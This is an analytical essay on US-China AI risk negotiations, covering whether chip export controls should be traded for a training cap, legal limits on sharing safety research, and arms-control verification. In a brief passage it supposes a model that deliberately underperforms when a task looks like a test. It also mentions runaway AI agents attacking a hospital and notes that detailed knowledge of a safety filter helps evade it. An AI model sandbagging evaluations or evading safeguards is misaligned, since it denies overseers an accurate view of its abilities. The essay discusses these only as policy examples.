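The two countries have previously agreed to limit their conduct in a technology dispute without the United States loosening its export controls. In February 2015 BIS put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying them with processors. That September, after President Barack Obama had threatened sanctions, he and Xi agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies for a time, but by late 2018 American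 officials were saying that China had broken the agreement.

The 2015 agreement, in which China promised not to steal trade secrets, shows that China will sometimes accept a limit without getting looser export controls in return. But China could keep that promise and still develop its own technology, while a cap on AI training could leave it permanently behind, so it might ask for chips in exchange for a cap. This remains untested in the talks because neither government has publicly proposed a cap to the other.

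## How does leaving the controls out change what rivals can agree?

Nobody knows what China would want in return for a cap on AI training, but economists and political scientists have studied the general question of when governments lose something by leaving a subject out of a negotiation.

### Adding and removing issues

An agreement can benefit two countries taken together and still fail because one of them would lose by it. Governments rarely pay each other cash to sign treaties, but the winner can give way on a second issue that matters more to the loser. Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the economics of exchange to show how linking issues this way lets governments complete more agreements that benefit both sides. They contrasted this with most of the well-known linkages of their day, in which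 a country used its strength on one issue to get its way on another. The American restriction on chip-design software in 2025 was closer to the second kind, because the United States imposed it and then lifted it to get magnets.

Adding an issue can also ruin a negotiation. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, examined how negotiators create, enlarge, shrink or destroy a "zone of possible agreement", the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. If two countries are close to agreeing on fishing rights and one brings in a border dispute, they may reach no agreement on either. Removing the border dispute would then help as much as adding a concession. Sebenius also warned that extra issues take time, require more information and can affect one another unexpectedly.

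### A worked example

Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are considering three measures, with the values below. The numbers are purely illustrative.

| Measure | Value to the United States | Value to China |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on frontier training | +6 | −2 |
| Full loosening of the chip controls | −3 | +5 |
| Incident channel | +1 | +1 |

The cap is worth −2 to China because it would freeze Chinese developers behind American ones. If the negotiators take each measure separately, China rejects the cap and the United States refuses to loosen the controls. They agree only on the channel, and each side gains 1. If they combine all three, the United States gains 6 − 3 + 1 = 4 and China gains −2 + 5 + 1 = 4. Keeping the controls out of the talks therefore leaves each side with 3 less.

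The real talks have similarly produced a promised channel but no limit on development. However, the example assumes that the American government wants a cap. Under Trump, the +6 in the table might be zero or negative.

Negotiators also have to consider that a package may fail. Suppose the two governments will sign either the whole package or nothing, and they reach agreement with probability p. Each side then gains 4p on average, compared with a certain gain of 1 from the channel alone, so linking the measures is better only if p exceeds 1/4. An official who thinks a chip deal has a one-in-five chance of getting through Congress should negotiate the channel separately.

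The governments could avoid this risk by signing the channel agreement first and bargaining over the cap and the chips afterwards. Each side would then gain 1 + 3p on average, which is more than 1 even if p is very small. This is a good reason to keep the controls out of talks about the channel, but not a reason to refuse to trade them for a cap in separate talks. The main danger is that a failure in one negotiation could disrupt the other, as the dispute over Taiwan disrupted talks on safety at sea.

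The result depends heavily on how much the United States would lose by loosening the controls. If it loses 7 from full loosening instead of 3, trading that for the cap leaves it with 6 − 7 = −1, so it refuses. But it could offer half as much, perhaps by licensing a limited number of Blackwell chips each year. If half the loosening has half the effect, the United States gains 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 from the trade and China gains −2 + 2.5 = 0.5. An official who rightly rejects full loosening can therefore still be wrong to reject every bargain over chips.

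No partial offer works, though, if full loosening would hurt the United States by more than 15. China loses 2 from the cap and would gain 5 from full loosening, so it needs at least two-fifths of full loosening to make up for the cap. If full loosening hurts the United States by 15, two-fifths of it hurts by 6, which is all that the United States gains from the cap. Above 15, no share of loosening leaves both sides better off, and the United States loses nothing by excluding the controls. The exact threshold assumes that harms and benefits rise in proportion to the loosening. If the first few thousand chips help China much more than they hurt the United States, a small trade could work even when the harm from full loosening would exceed 15.

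A bargain is also impossible if China values full loosening of the controls at 2 or less, since even that would not make up for the cap. China has been reluctant to let companies buy the H200, so such a low value is conceivable, at least for finished chips.

Neither side knows the other's numbers, and each has a reason to exaggerate its own costs. When an American official says that the controls are not negotiable, the cost of loosening them may really be 20, or it may be 5 and the official is ruling out concessions to get better terms. Chinese negotiators cannot tell which is true from the statement alone.

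### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

In the example, each government cares only about its own gains. Joseph Grieco, a political scientist, argued that governments do not behave this way towards possible enemies. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (Grieco 1988) argues that a state will refuse to join an arrangement, or will leave it, if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own gain would be large. Lieshout, another scholar of international relations, summarises the argument as saying that a state cares less about maximising its payoff than about preventing any loss of relative capability, on which its security ultimately depends.

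Grieco expressed this idea in a short formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is what the state gains, W is what its partner gains, and U is how much the state values the result. The number k is how much the state minds falling behind. If k is 1, each point by which the partner's gain exceeds the state's cancels one point of the state's own gain.

In the version of the example where the United States loses 7 from full loosening, half loosening gives the United States 2.5 and China 0.5. If k is 1, China values this at 0.5 − (2.5 − 0.5) = −1.5 and refuses, although it would gain something. Two-thirds of full loosening would give each side about 1.3, and both would accept. If neither side cared about relative gains, they could agree on any share of full loosening between 40 and 86 percent. If k is 1 for both, the range shrinks to between 59 and 74 percent. They can still agree, but they have to divide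 the gains much more evenly, which is hard when neither side knows what the other's gains are worth.

Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead in chips implies a high k, but it doesn't imply that American officials should care equally about relative gains on every subject. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traces the concern to the constraints that states face rather than to a fixed preference. In Powell's model, a state cares about falling behind when its partner could use the advantage to attack. If war would do so little damage that an attack is a real possibility, cooperation collapses. If war would be very destructive, the same two states can cooperate even though one gains more. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so a war would be extremely destructive, and on Powell's account this should make unequal gains easier to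 accept. An American official might answer that advanced AI could reduce the damage to one side, for example by helping it find the other's missile submarines.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more competitors. The United States and China come close to the two-state case at the frontier of AI, which supports Grieco's view. Snidal also found that the concern matters much less when the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. A training cap probably is a prisoner's dilemma. The incident channel may not be, because a government whose runaway AI agents are attacking a Chinese hospital usually has good reason to tell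 China that it did not send them.

### Distrust, later rounds and chips that stay sold

The example assumes that both sides will keep their promises. If China instead takes the chips and secretly breaks the cap, the United States loses 3 and gets none of the 6 it expected. Leaving the channel aside, the United States gains 3 if China complies and loses 3 if China cheats, so it should accept the trade only if it thinks China is more likely than not to comply. If the chips would do more harm in a secret programme, so that the United States would lose 7, it must be more than 70 percent sure that China will comply. China has a similar problem, because it is left with −2 if it accepts the cap and Congress then cancels the licences.

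Considering only a single trade also makes the prospects for agreement look too poor, because the two governments will deal with each other for decades. In *Issue Linkage and the Evolution of International Cooperation*, McGinnis (1986) showed that two players in several repeated prisoner's dilemmas at once can, by linking the games, cooperate in some where cooperation would not be rational in isolation. A Chinese official tempted to break the cap would have to consider losing next year's chips as well as the cap itself.

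The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo reached a more qualified conclusion in *Issue Linkage, Delegation, and International Policy Cooperation*. If China values its chip supply far more than it would gain by breaking the terms of sale, the threat to stop the supply is stronger than the chip deal needs, and the United States can also use it to enforce a promise on another issue. This works if the two issues are separable, but less well if they are complements, meaning that success on one makes success on the other more valuable. Losing one complement already removes much of the other's value, so a threat to end both adds little. Spagnolo argues that it can then be better to give the issues to different independent agencies. The United States had a looser division of labour in 2024, when White House and State Department officials led the delegation to Geneva and the Commerce Department ran the chip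 controls.

The United States cannot take back chips that China has already bought, so the threat to stop selling more remains useful only if each new generation of American chips is much better than the old ones and China cannot make equivalents. Both conditions hold today, but China is spending heavily to develop its own equivalents.

Records of successful and failed negotiations over European military alliances provide some evidence on how linkage works in practice. *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) found that offers of trade cooperation substantially increased the chance of agreement between 1860 and 1945. *Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast 2013) put the increase at 36 percentage points, or at most 23 after allowing for offers that historians might have missed. Between 1815 and 1859, however, such offers seemed to reduce the chance of agreement. The sample had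 only 12 trade offers in 308 negotiations from 1815 to 1945. These governments were also trying to become allies, so they had less reason than the United States and China to worry that the other side would use its gains against them.

### Agreements under the Cold War embargo

The Cold War is a closer comparison. From January 1950 until March 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on sales to communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which had no founding treaty. Its members kept lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and a member generally needed the consent of all the others to make an exception. They shortened the lists in 1954 and 1958, mainly because European governments wanted more trade. The Soviet Union resented the embargo but did not make its removal a condition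 for arms control.

The two superpowers could therefore reach several agreements while the embargo remained in force. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct line between Washington and Moscow. They encrypted it with Norwegian machines that anyone could buy, and each side supplied reels of random tape to scramble its own messages. This way, neither side had to share secret technology or show the other how it protected its more sensitive communications.

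In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators had tried for years to ban underground tests as well, but these were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Leaving underground tests out made an agreement possible, but it also let both countries go on testing new warheads underground for decades.

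Linking issues had mixed results in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. President Richard Nixon delayed the start of the talks in 1969, hoping that the Soviet Union would help him with Vietnam and the Middle East. He got little for the delay, and the talks began that November. Linking two kinds of weapon worked much better. Soviet negotiators wanted to limit only missile defences, but the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles too, because each side would need more missiles if the other could shoot some of them down. In May 1972 the two governments signed agreements limiting both on the same day.

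Congress then tried linking trade to human rights. The United States had promised the Soviet Union normal tariffs in October 1972, but Congress made them conditional on freer emigration, mainly for Soviet Jews. In January 1975 the Soviet government rejected the trade agreement, partly because Congress had also tightly limited American credit. Jewish emigration fell from about 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975. Arms control talks continued and led to a second SALT treaty in 1979. The talks might not have survived if the two governments had tied them to the trade agreement.

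### Reykjavik

The clearest case of a package that failed came at the summit between President Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. By the second morning, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation*, they had agreed in principle to halve their long-range nuclear forces and remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The Soviet Union would keep 100 warheads on such missiles in Asia, and the United States could keep 100 on its own territory.

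In return, Gorbachev wanted limits on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme Reagan had begun with the aim of shooting down nuclear missiles, partly from space. The 1972 treaty on missile defences limited such systems, but the two governments disagreed about how much testing it allowed. Gorbachev asked both sides to stay in the treaty for ten years and to test space-based parts only in laboratories during that time. Reagan agreed to the ten years but refused to restrict the tests to laboratories.

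Reagan had tried to separate the subjects. On the first afternoon he said that if they could agree on long-range weapons, the agreement "should not be held hostage to progress in other areas", according to the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986). In the last session he suggested leaving the dispute over testing to a later meeting in Washington. Gorbachev replied that "without that there was no package", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Reykjavik (Reagan-Gorbachev) Summit 4th session* (1986). By then both men had said they were willing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons, but they left without an agreement.

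Gorbachev's reasons were close to Grieco's theory. He feared that the Soviet Union would give up its missiles while the United States developed a defence against them, and he told Reagan that the loser in an unequal agreement would later take steps to undermine it. He also distinguished between economic favours and military risks, much as Raimondo did in 2023. He said he would have understood if Reagan had asked him to buy American grain to help farmers.

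Reagan had offered to share the results of the research, arguing that defences would threaten nobody if everyone had them. Gorbachev did not believe him. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) recounts his reply that the United States would not even share milking machines. Gorbachev was exaggerating, but CoCom did restrict much ordinary industrial technology, including advanced machine tools. The embargo was not on the agenda, yet it made an American promise to share technology hard to believe. An American offer to share the benefits of AI with China would be hard to believe for the same reason while the chip controls are in force.

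Gorbachev may have demanded too much in return for the package. Savranskaya and Blanton report that his scientists had already told him the Soviet Union could overcome a missile defence easily and cheaply. By 30 October he was ready to accept some testing outside laboratories, though not in space, but the political opportunity had passed. Savranskaya and Blanton also show that American military leaders objected to eliminating ballistic missiles, because replacing them would require large increases in spending on conventional forces. Even if Reagan had agreed to confine testing to laboratories, he might not have been able to carry out the agreement.

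On the evening the summit ended, Gorbachev told reporters that his major concessions would remain on offer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Concessions to Stay on Table, Gorbachev Says* (1986). On 28 February 1987 he announced that the Soviet Union would negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately. That December the two leaders signed a treaty banning all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and their governments destroyed 2,692 missiles under it.

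Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 despite a scandal over the embargo. Earlier that year, the public had learned that a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian company had broken CoCom rules by selling the Soviet Union machinery for making quieter submarine propellers. That summer, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The embargo also did not stop the two leaders from trusting each other more. Hunt and Reynolds relate in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988* that a reporter in Red Square asked Reagan in May 1988 whether he still thought the Soviet Union was an "evil empire", and he said that he had been talking about another time.

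The treaty on intermediate-range missiles was like the incident channel in the worked example. Both sides wanted it, and putting it in a package delayed it by about a year. But separating it did not produce the larger bargain over long-range weapons. The Soviet Union also had to drop its demand for a prior agreement on missile defence, which it did in September 1989. The two governments signed a treaty on long-range weapons in July 1991. It reduced each side to 6,000 warheads, a figure Reagan had already proposed at Reykjavik, and did not come close to eliminating these weapons.

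### Why chips are different

The Cold War record suggests that rivals can reach useful agreements without discussing an embargo. But CoCom's embargo mostly restricted different goods from the ones that arms treaties limited. The Soviet Union could build its own missiles, so it could sign the 1972 freeze without first asking to buy American computers. The freeze left it with about 1,600 land-based launchers for long-range missiles, compared with 1,054 for the United States.

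A few restricted goods did matter for missiles. In 1972 the United States let the Soviet Union buy 164 American machines for grinding miniature ball bearings, which are used in guidance systems. Critics later said the machines had made Soviet missiles more accurate, though others thought Soviet engineers could have achieved the same accuracy without them. The machines did not change how many launchers the Soviet Union could keep under the treaty.

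The United States is protecting AI chips, which a developer would also need to train a model up to a cap, so the values in the worked example depend on one another. A cap set above China's present level is worth more to China with chips than without them. The United States would also lose less by selling chips if the cap held, because Chinese companies could use them to run models or train smaller ones but not to overtake American developers. If China broke the cap, the same chips would help it train the models that the cap was meant to prevent. A cap can therefore help the United States lose less by loosening the controls only if it can check that China is complying.

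The controls also reduce what the United States would gain from a cap. They already slow Chinese training without an agreement and without slowing American companies. An American official who thinks the controls work well may see little reason to accept a cap that binds both countries. In SALT, by contrast, the two governments could agree on missile limits without settling who could buy computers.

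The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a closer parallel in this respect, because the same reactors and materials can be used for both electricity and bombs. Its negotiators made access to technology part of the deal. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections in return for a promise of access to nuclear technology for peaceful use. But the treaty was mainly a bargain between strong countries and weaker ones, and supplying the technology was dangerous even when the recipient promised to use it peacefully. India, which never signed the treaty, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries responded by tightening their export controls together.

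## What may the two sides' experts tell each other about AI safety?

Technology protection policies restrict what experts can say in AI risk talks as well as what negotiators can offer. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to use the talks to regularly exchange best practices, such as how they test models for dangerous abilities and keep them within safe environments. American companies and universities hold much of that knowledge. Their staff can break export control law by explaining a controlled part of it to a Chinese counterpart, and a wilful violation carries up to twenty years in prison.

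### When a conversation counts as an export

The US rule on deemed exports treats sharing know-how with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. According to BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the rule covers "technology" and source code, which is the version of a program that people write and read. It doesn't cover object code, the version that machines run, so a Chinese visitor to a Californian laboratory may be free to run a program but not to read its source code. Technology means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use an item. A researcher can release it by talking, sharing a document or letting a visitor inspect a machine. The same conversation in Geneva or Shanghai would be an ordinary export, which can also need a licence.

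Deemed export rules apply to almost any foreigner. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, list tourists, students, scholars and diplomats, and exempt only people with American citizenship, a green card or protected status, such as refugees. The rules that apply depend on a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so a Chinese citizen who has since become a permanent resident of Britain is treated as British.

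An American needs a licence to share technology only if the technology is controlled and sending it to the listener's country would require one. In AI, this mostly affects hardware. The Commerce Control List covers the know-how behind advanced chips, so an Nvidia engineer cannot explain an unpublished design to a Chinese colleague without a licence. But the list has no entry for ways of testing whether a model deceives its users, or of training it to refuse dangerous requests. An American whose employer agrees can usually describe those methods, even confidential ones, to a professor at an unlisted Chinese university without a licence.

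Subjects close to weapons are harder to discuss. The Energy Department controls technology for producing nuclear materials, and the State Department controls defence services. An expert who wanted to explain why a model's advice on enriching uranium was correct would have to meet the Energy Department's requirements.

### Published papers and fundamental research

Most academic work on AI safety is outside BIS's rules because they do not apply to published information. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) extends this exclusion to unpublished manuscripts that authors send to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or organisers of open conferences, intending to publish them.

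A second exemption covers the results of fundamental research. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have not accepted secrecy restrictions. Suppose two American academics find a way to detect when a model is lying. If they intend to publish it, they can discuss it with a Chinese colleague before writing the paper. A company that sponsored the work can check the draft for its own confidential information without ending the exemption. But if the company can suppress the finding itself, the exemption does not apply until the company gives up that right.

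The exemption covers researchers' findings, but not everything they use in the research. If Nvidia lends the academics confidential chip designs for an experiment, those designs are still controlled.

These exemptions protect a lot of cooperation. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other country. Most of the Americans' papers, however, have no foreign co-author. The exemptions help less with the newest dangers, because AI companies usually find these while testing unreleased models and may keep the results confidential. A company can remove the legal obstacle by publishing the results, but this makes them available to everyone, including criminals.

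### What a listing forbids

In January 2025 BIS put Zhipu, a Beijing company that develops large language models, on the Entity List along with nine related companies. Eight months earlier, Zhipu had been the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises made at a summit in Seoul. BIS said it listed Zhipu for contributing to China's military modernisation through advanced AI research (Federal Register, 2025). Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and would not affect its business much (Zhang, 2025).

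BIS then added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Entity List in March. *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) accuses the academy of developing large models and advanced chips for defence purposes and of trying to acquire American goods to support China's military. Neither this notice nor the earlier one describes the evidence.

Americans may still meet people from both organisations, read their papers and publish with them. A listing applies only to items subject to BIS's rules, which exclude published work and fundamental research. It covers all items that are subject to the rules, including technology too ordinary to appear on the Commerce Control List. An American company could describe a confidential safety test to a professor at an unlisted university without a licence, but it would need one to describe the test to a Zhipu engineer, and BIS would review the application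 with a presumption of denial.

The restriction depends on who employs the listener. BIS gives the example of an Indian on sabbatical from a listed organisation. Because he still works there, BIS treats him as the organisation, and a company needs a licence to show him even unlisted technology. If he had left for good, the company would need a licence only for technology that requires one for India. By the same reasoning, an American laboratory can share more with a former employee of the Beijing Academy than with a current employee who is visiting.

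Some institutions are more cautious than the rules require. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* tells staff that the fundamental research exemption does not cover collaborations with listed parties. BIS's definition of the exemption contains no such exception, although a joint project can easily involve equipment or confidential data that the exemption does not cover. A university that allows such a project gains little and risks prosecution. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that Zhipu's listing would harm cooperation, which could happen even where cooperation is legal.

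A listing is also harder to remove than to impose. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds organisations by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. If American negotiators wanted to remove the Beijing Academy in return for a Chinese promise on AI safety, any department on the committee could block the removal unless the president intervened.

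### How Huawei's listing disrupted technical standards

BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, on the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Six days later the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based association that publishes journals and sets standards, issued a statement on members from listed organisations and stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers. TechNode's *Science publisher IEEE raises ban on Huawei employees after protest* (2019) reported that the China Computer Federation suspended ties with IEEE, and that ten Chinese academic societies protested. The American government then clarified that export controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing, according to South China Morning Post's *US-based engineering body IEEE reinstates Huawei employees*. IEEE replaced its statement on 2 June (IEEE, 2019).

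It took five years to settle how American export rules apply to work on technical standards. Engineers from rival companies explain their technology to one another when they meet to agree on how phones and networks should work. BIS (2024) recounts that it gave American companies a temporary licence to keep developing 5G standards with Huawei, then issued a permanent but narrow exception in June 2020. The exception did not help when other listed organisations took part, and participants in standards meetings often do not know who employs the others. Some American companies stopped sharing information, and standards bodies became less willing to meet in the United States.

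BIS widened the exception in September 2022 to cover many other listed organisations. It still left out many organisations listed under additional provisions, and BIS had added more than 400 such organisations since June 2020. In July 2024 BIS gave up its authority over the release of certain technology and software for standards work if the resulting standard is or will be "published", according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department, BIS Issues New Rule To Help Safeguard U.S. Role* (2024). BIS had concluded that losing American influence over standards endangered national security much more than letting listed organisations hear about low-level technology.

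The 2024 exemption could help AI risk talks. If American and Chinese engineers drafted a public standard for describing AI accidents, staff from Zhipu and the Beijing Academy could probably take part. But the exemption would not apply if the two governments wanted to keep the standard secret, as they might for a channel about national security emergencies.

### Official and unofficial science

The two governments have also narrowed their own scientific cooperation. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed an agreement under which American and Chinese agencies have worked together on subjects from earthquakes to public health. One joint study in the 1990s showed that folic acid taken around the start of pregnancy prevents many serious birth defects. The agreement lapsed in August 2024, and on 13 December the governments renewed it for five years with tighter terms. The State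 Department said the new version covered only basic research and would not help develop critical and emerging technologies.

AI safety fits badly into the new agreement. The White House's 2024 list of critical and emerging technologies includes AI, and specifically technologies for improving its safety. American officials could perhaps treat a study of how neural networks learn as basic research, but they would find it hard to defend a joint project to build better safeguards for a frontier model. The agreement does not forbid such a project, and universities and companies do not need the agreement to cooperate. But government scientists who want to work on AI safety with China will probably need a separate mandate, which the new AI dialogue could provide.

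Unofficial meetings can go further in some ways. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. David Edelman, one of the American participants, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that such meetings let experts explore where policies might overlap, while governments can deny any part in the results. Participants can discuss when one country should warn the other of an accident without revealing how a model works, but they can't test a model that its developer won't let them see.

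### Access to the models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. It decided not to release the model publicly, but let selected organisations use it to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The programme grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

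Anthropic had a good reason to refuse, because a model that helps defenders find software flaws can also help attackers find them. But refusing also carried a risk, because Chinese banks and hospitals use much of the same software as American ones, and criminals who broke into a Chinese network could attack others from there. Anthropic could reduce this risk without sharing the model by reporting each flaw to the company or volunteers who maintain the software, who could then send a fix to every user.

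On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos made safer for general use by safeguards that block sensitive questions about cyberattacks and biology. Three days later the American government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public entirely. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5, which had lasted more than two weeks, but still limited the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users.

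The order also shows that the government can restrict a model without listing it in advance. In January 2025 the Biden administration had created a control category, 4E091, for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It covered the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule on remote computing removed this category. Unpublished weights are probably still subject to BIS's general rules, so a company could not simply send them to Zhipu.

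Published weights are the exception, so American experts can download China's open models, test them and tell their Chinese counterparts what they found. Chinese experts cannot do the same with Mythos. They have to rely on what Anthropic publishes or what American officials choose to tell them, and they have little reason to accept an American warning about a model they cannot examine.

### Which safety research is easiest to share?

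Bucknall and colleagues asked where rivals could work together with the least risk to their security. For each of four research areas, they considered whether cooperation would advance AI in general, help the rival catch up, expose other secrets or give the rival an opportunity to do harm. They judged that verification mechanisms and shared protocols were the easiest areas to cooperate on.

Verification mechanisms are technical ways to check claims about an AI system. A method for confirming how much computing power a developer used does not improve the developer's models. But designing such a method may require detailed knowledge of each side's chips, and a partner could build in a hidden flaw that would let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws. Inspectors using these tools in a data centre could also learn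 secrets unrelated to the check.

Shared protocols carry the least risk because they mostly contain what both sides already know. The governments could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to report and what a report should contain, none of which they have published for their new channel. They could also set standards for protecting model weights from theft without revealing how any company protects its own. Such protocols help the two sides coordinate on problems they both understand, but are less useful when one side has found a danger the other has missed.

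Infrastructure, the third area, includes testing software and computing power. The British government's AI safety institute has published Inspect, a set of tools for testing models that anyone can use without learning British secrets. A shared computing centre is much riskier, since researchers could use the chips for work unrelated to safety or tamper with the system. It could also require an American licence if it supplied enough computing power to Chinese companies.

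The hardest area is evaluation, or testing what a model can do. Testers try to get a model's best performance on a dangerous task, because a weak result may only mean that they prompted it poorly. Their techniques can also make the model more useful. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A good test of whether a model can help design a pathogen can also help someone who wants such a model to measure their progress. Rivals could more easily cooperate on tests for false or biased answers, or on ways to tell whether a model's training data included the test questions.

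Bucknall and colleagues weighed only the risks of cooperation and left its benefits to later work. Some of them also work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. Even so, their judgement on evaluations poses a difficulty for supporters of such exchanges, because tests for dangerous abilities are among the first things MacCarthy and Schonander want the two governments to discuss.

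### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar problem with permissive action links, the locks that stop people from using a nuclear weapon without a code. It began fitting them to its own weapons in the early 1960s and wanted the Soviet Union to have them too, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could also start a war. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, and the Americans shared the locks' basic design with the Soviet Union, but not the design of the warheads.

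The political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied this case in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He argues that rivals can share a simple safety technology as a general idea, but that sharing a complex one requires specialists from both countries to work closely together and trust one another. Drawing on his work, Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough for Americans to explain without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

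Later locks were much more complex. Engineers placed them deep inside the warhead so that a thief could not bypass them, so explaining the lock could also reveal how the warhead worked. The New York Times reported in 2007 that the Clinton administration had refused to share the technology with China in the early 1990s for this reason. The Bush administration likewise withheld it from Pakistan after 2001, though it paid for training and other security equipment. Pakistani officials also worried that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

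Safeguards for AI models can be simple or complex in the same way. An American expert can explain the idea of a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons without giving much away. But knowing exactly which questions it blocks and which still get through would help someone evade it. As with the later locks, the details a Chinese developer would need to copy the safeguard are close to those an attacker would need to defeat it.

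### What experts can tell each other in practice

If an American company discovered that its new model performs badly on purpose when a task looks like a test, its researchers could, without a licence, publish the finding and explain how they noticed. Chinese developers could then check their own models. To give the Beijing Academy the unpublished software they had used, the researchers would need a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. They would be unlikely to give any Chinese organisation the prompts that finally made the model show its full skill at hacking, because those prompts would also help people use the model to hack.

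An emergency warning would face fewer legal obstacles than a long research project. BIS controls some technology for breaking into computers, but since 2022 it has exempted information that people exchange to report a software flaw or respond to a cyberattack. American experts could therefore generally tell a Chinese hospital which flaw runaway AI agents had used to break in and how to fix it. The American government might still hesitate to reveal the flaw if its own spies were using it.

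The chip controls and the Entity List are not the main obstacle to sharing most safety knowledge. Experts can already share general methods, published results and warnings, and they need licences mainly for chip technology and for confidential work with listed organisations. Companies and governments choose to keep secret most of what would best help China understand the newest dangers. Looser chip controls would not give them a reason to release it, because a detailed account of what a model can do to an enemy is also useful to that enemy.

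## Can limits on AI be verified while the technology is guarded?

An inspector would ask to see many of the details that American and Chinese experts keep from each other. Verification, the means by which each party to an agreement checks that the others comply, therefore has to work around the same secrecy.

### Why inspections can ruin an agreement

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that arms control often fails because inspections reveal too much. If one country promises not to arm, its rival has to learn enough from inspections to catch cheating. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. But the same inspections may expose the country's weaknesses, and the rival may then do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement. The security requirement is that inspections must not reveal that much. An agreement that depends on inspections is possible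 only if some level of openness meets both requirements.

Their model shows how much openness the rival needs. If one ignores the lower value that governments put on future benefits, a country will keep its promise when

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the country loses if its cheating is discovered, G is what it gains if the arming succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose, with invented values, that S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If λ is 0.1, the right side is 4, and the rival needs to detect only one attempt in three. If λ is 0.2, the right side is 9, and the rival needs to detect seven in eight. A weapon that a country can build twice as fast therefore requires much closer inspection.

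The model implies that the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed only cheating. The inspected country could keep opening up until its rival was satisfied. In practice, inspectors see other things too. Saddam Hussein had suspended Iraq's banned weapons programmes by 1996, but he obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the office that ran his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and inspectors could have learned how to do it. American officials thought he was hiding weapons, and that belief contributed to the 2003 invasion.

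Governments have avoided the problem by limiting things they can count from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in shipyards where spies could see them. They did not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military planes and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly it had prepared for war. The 1972 freeze on missile launchers was possible because governments could count the launchers by satellite.

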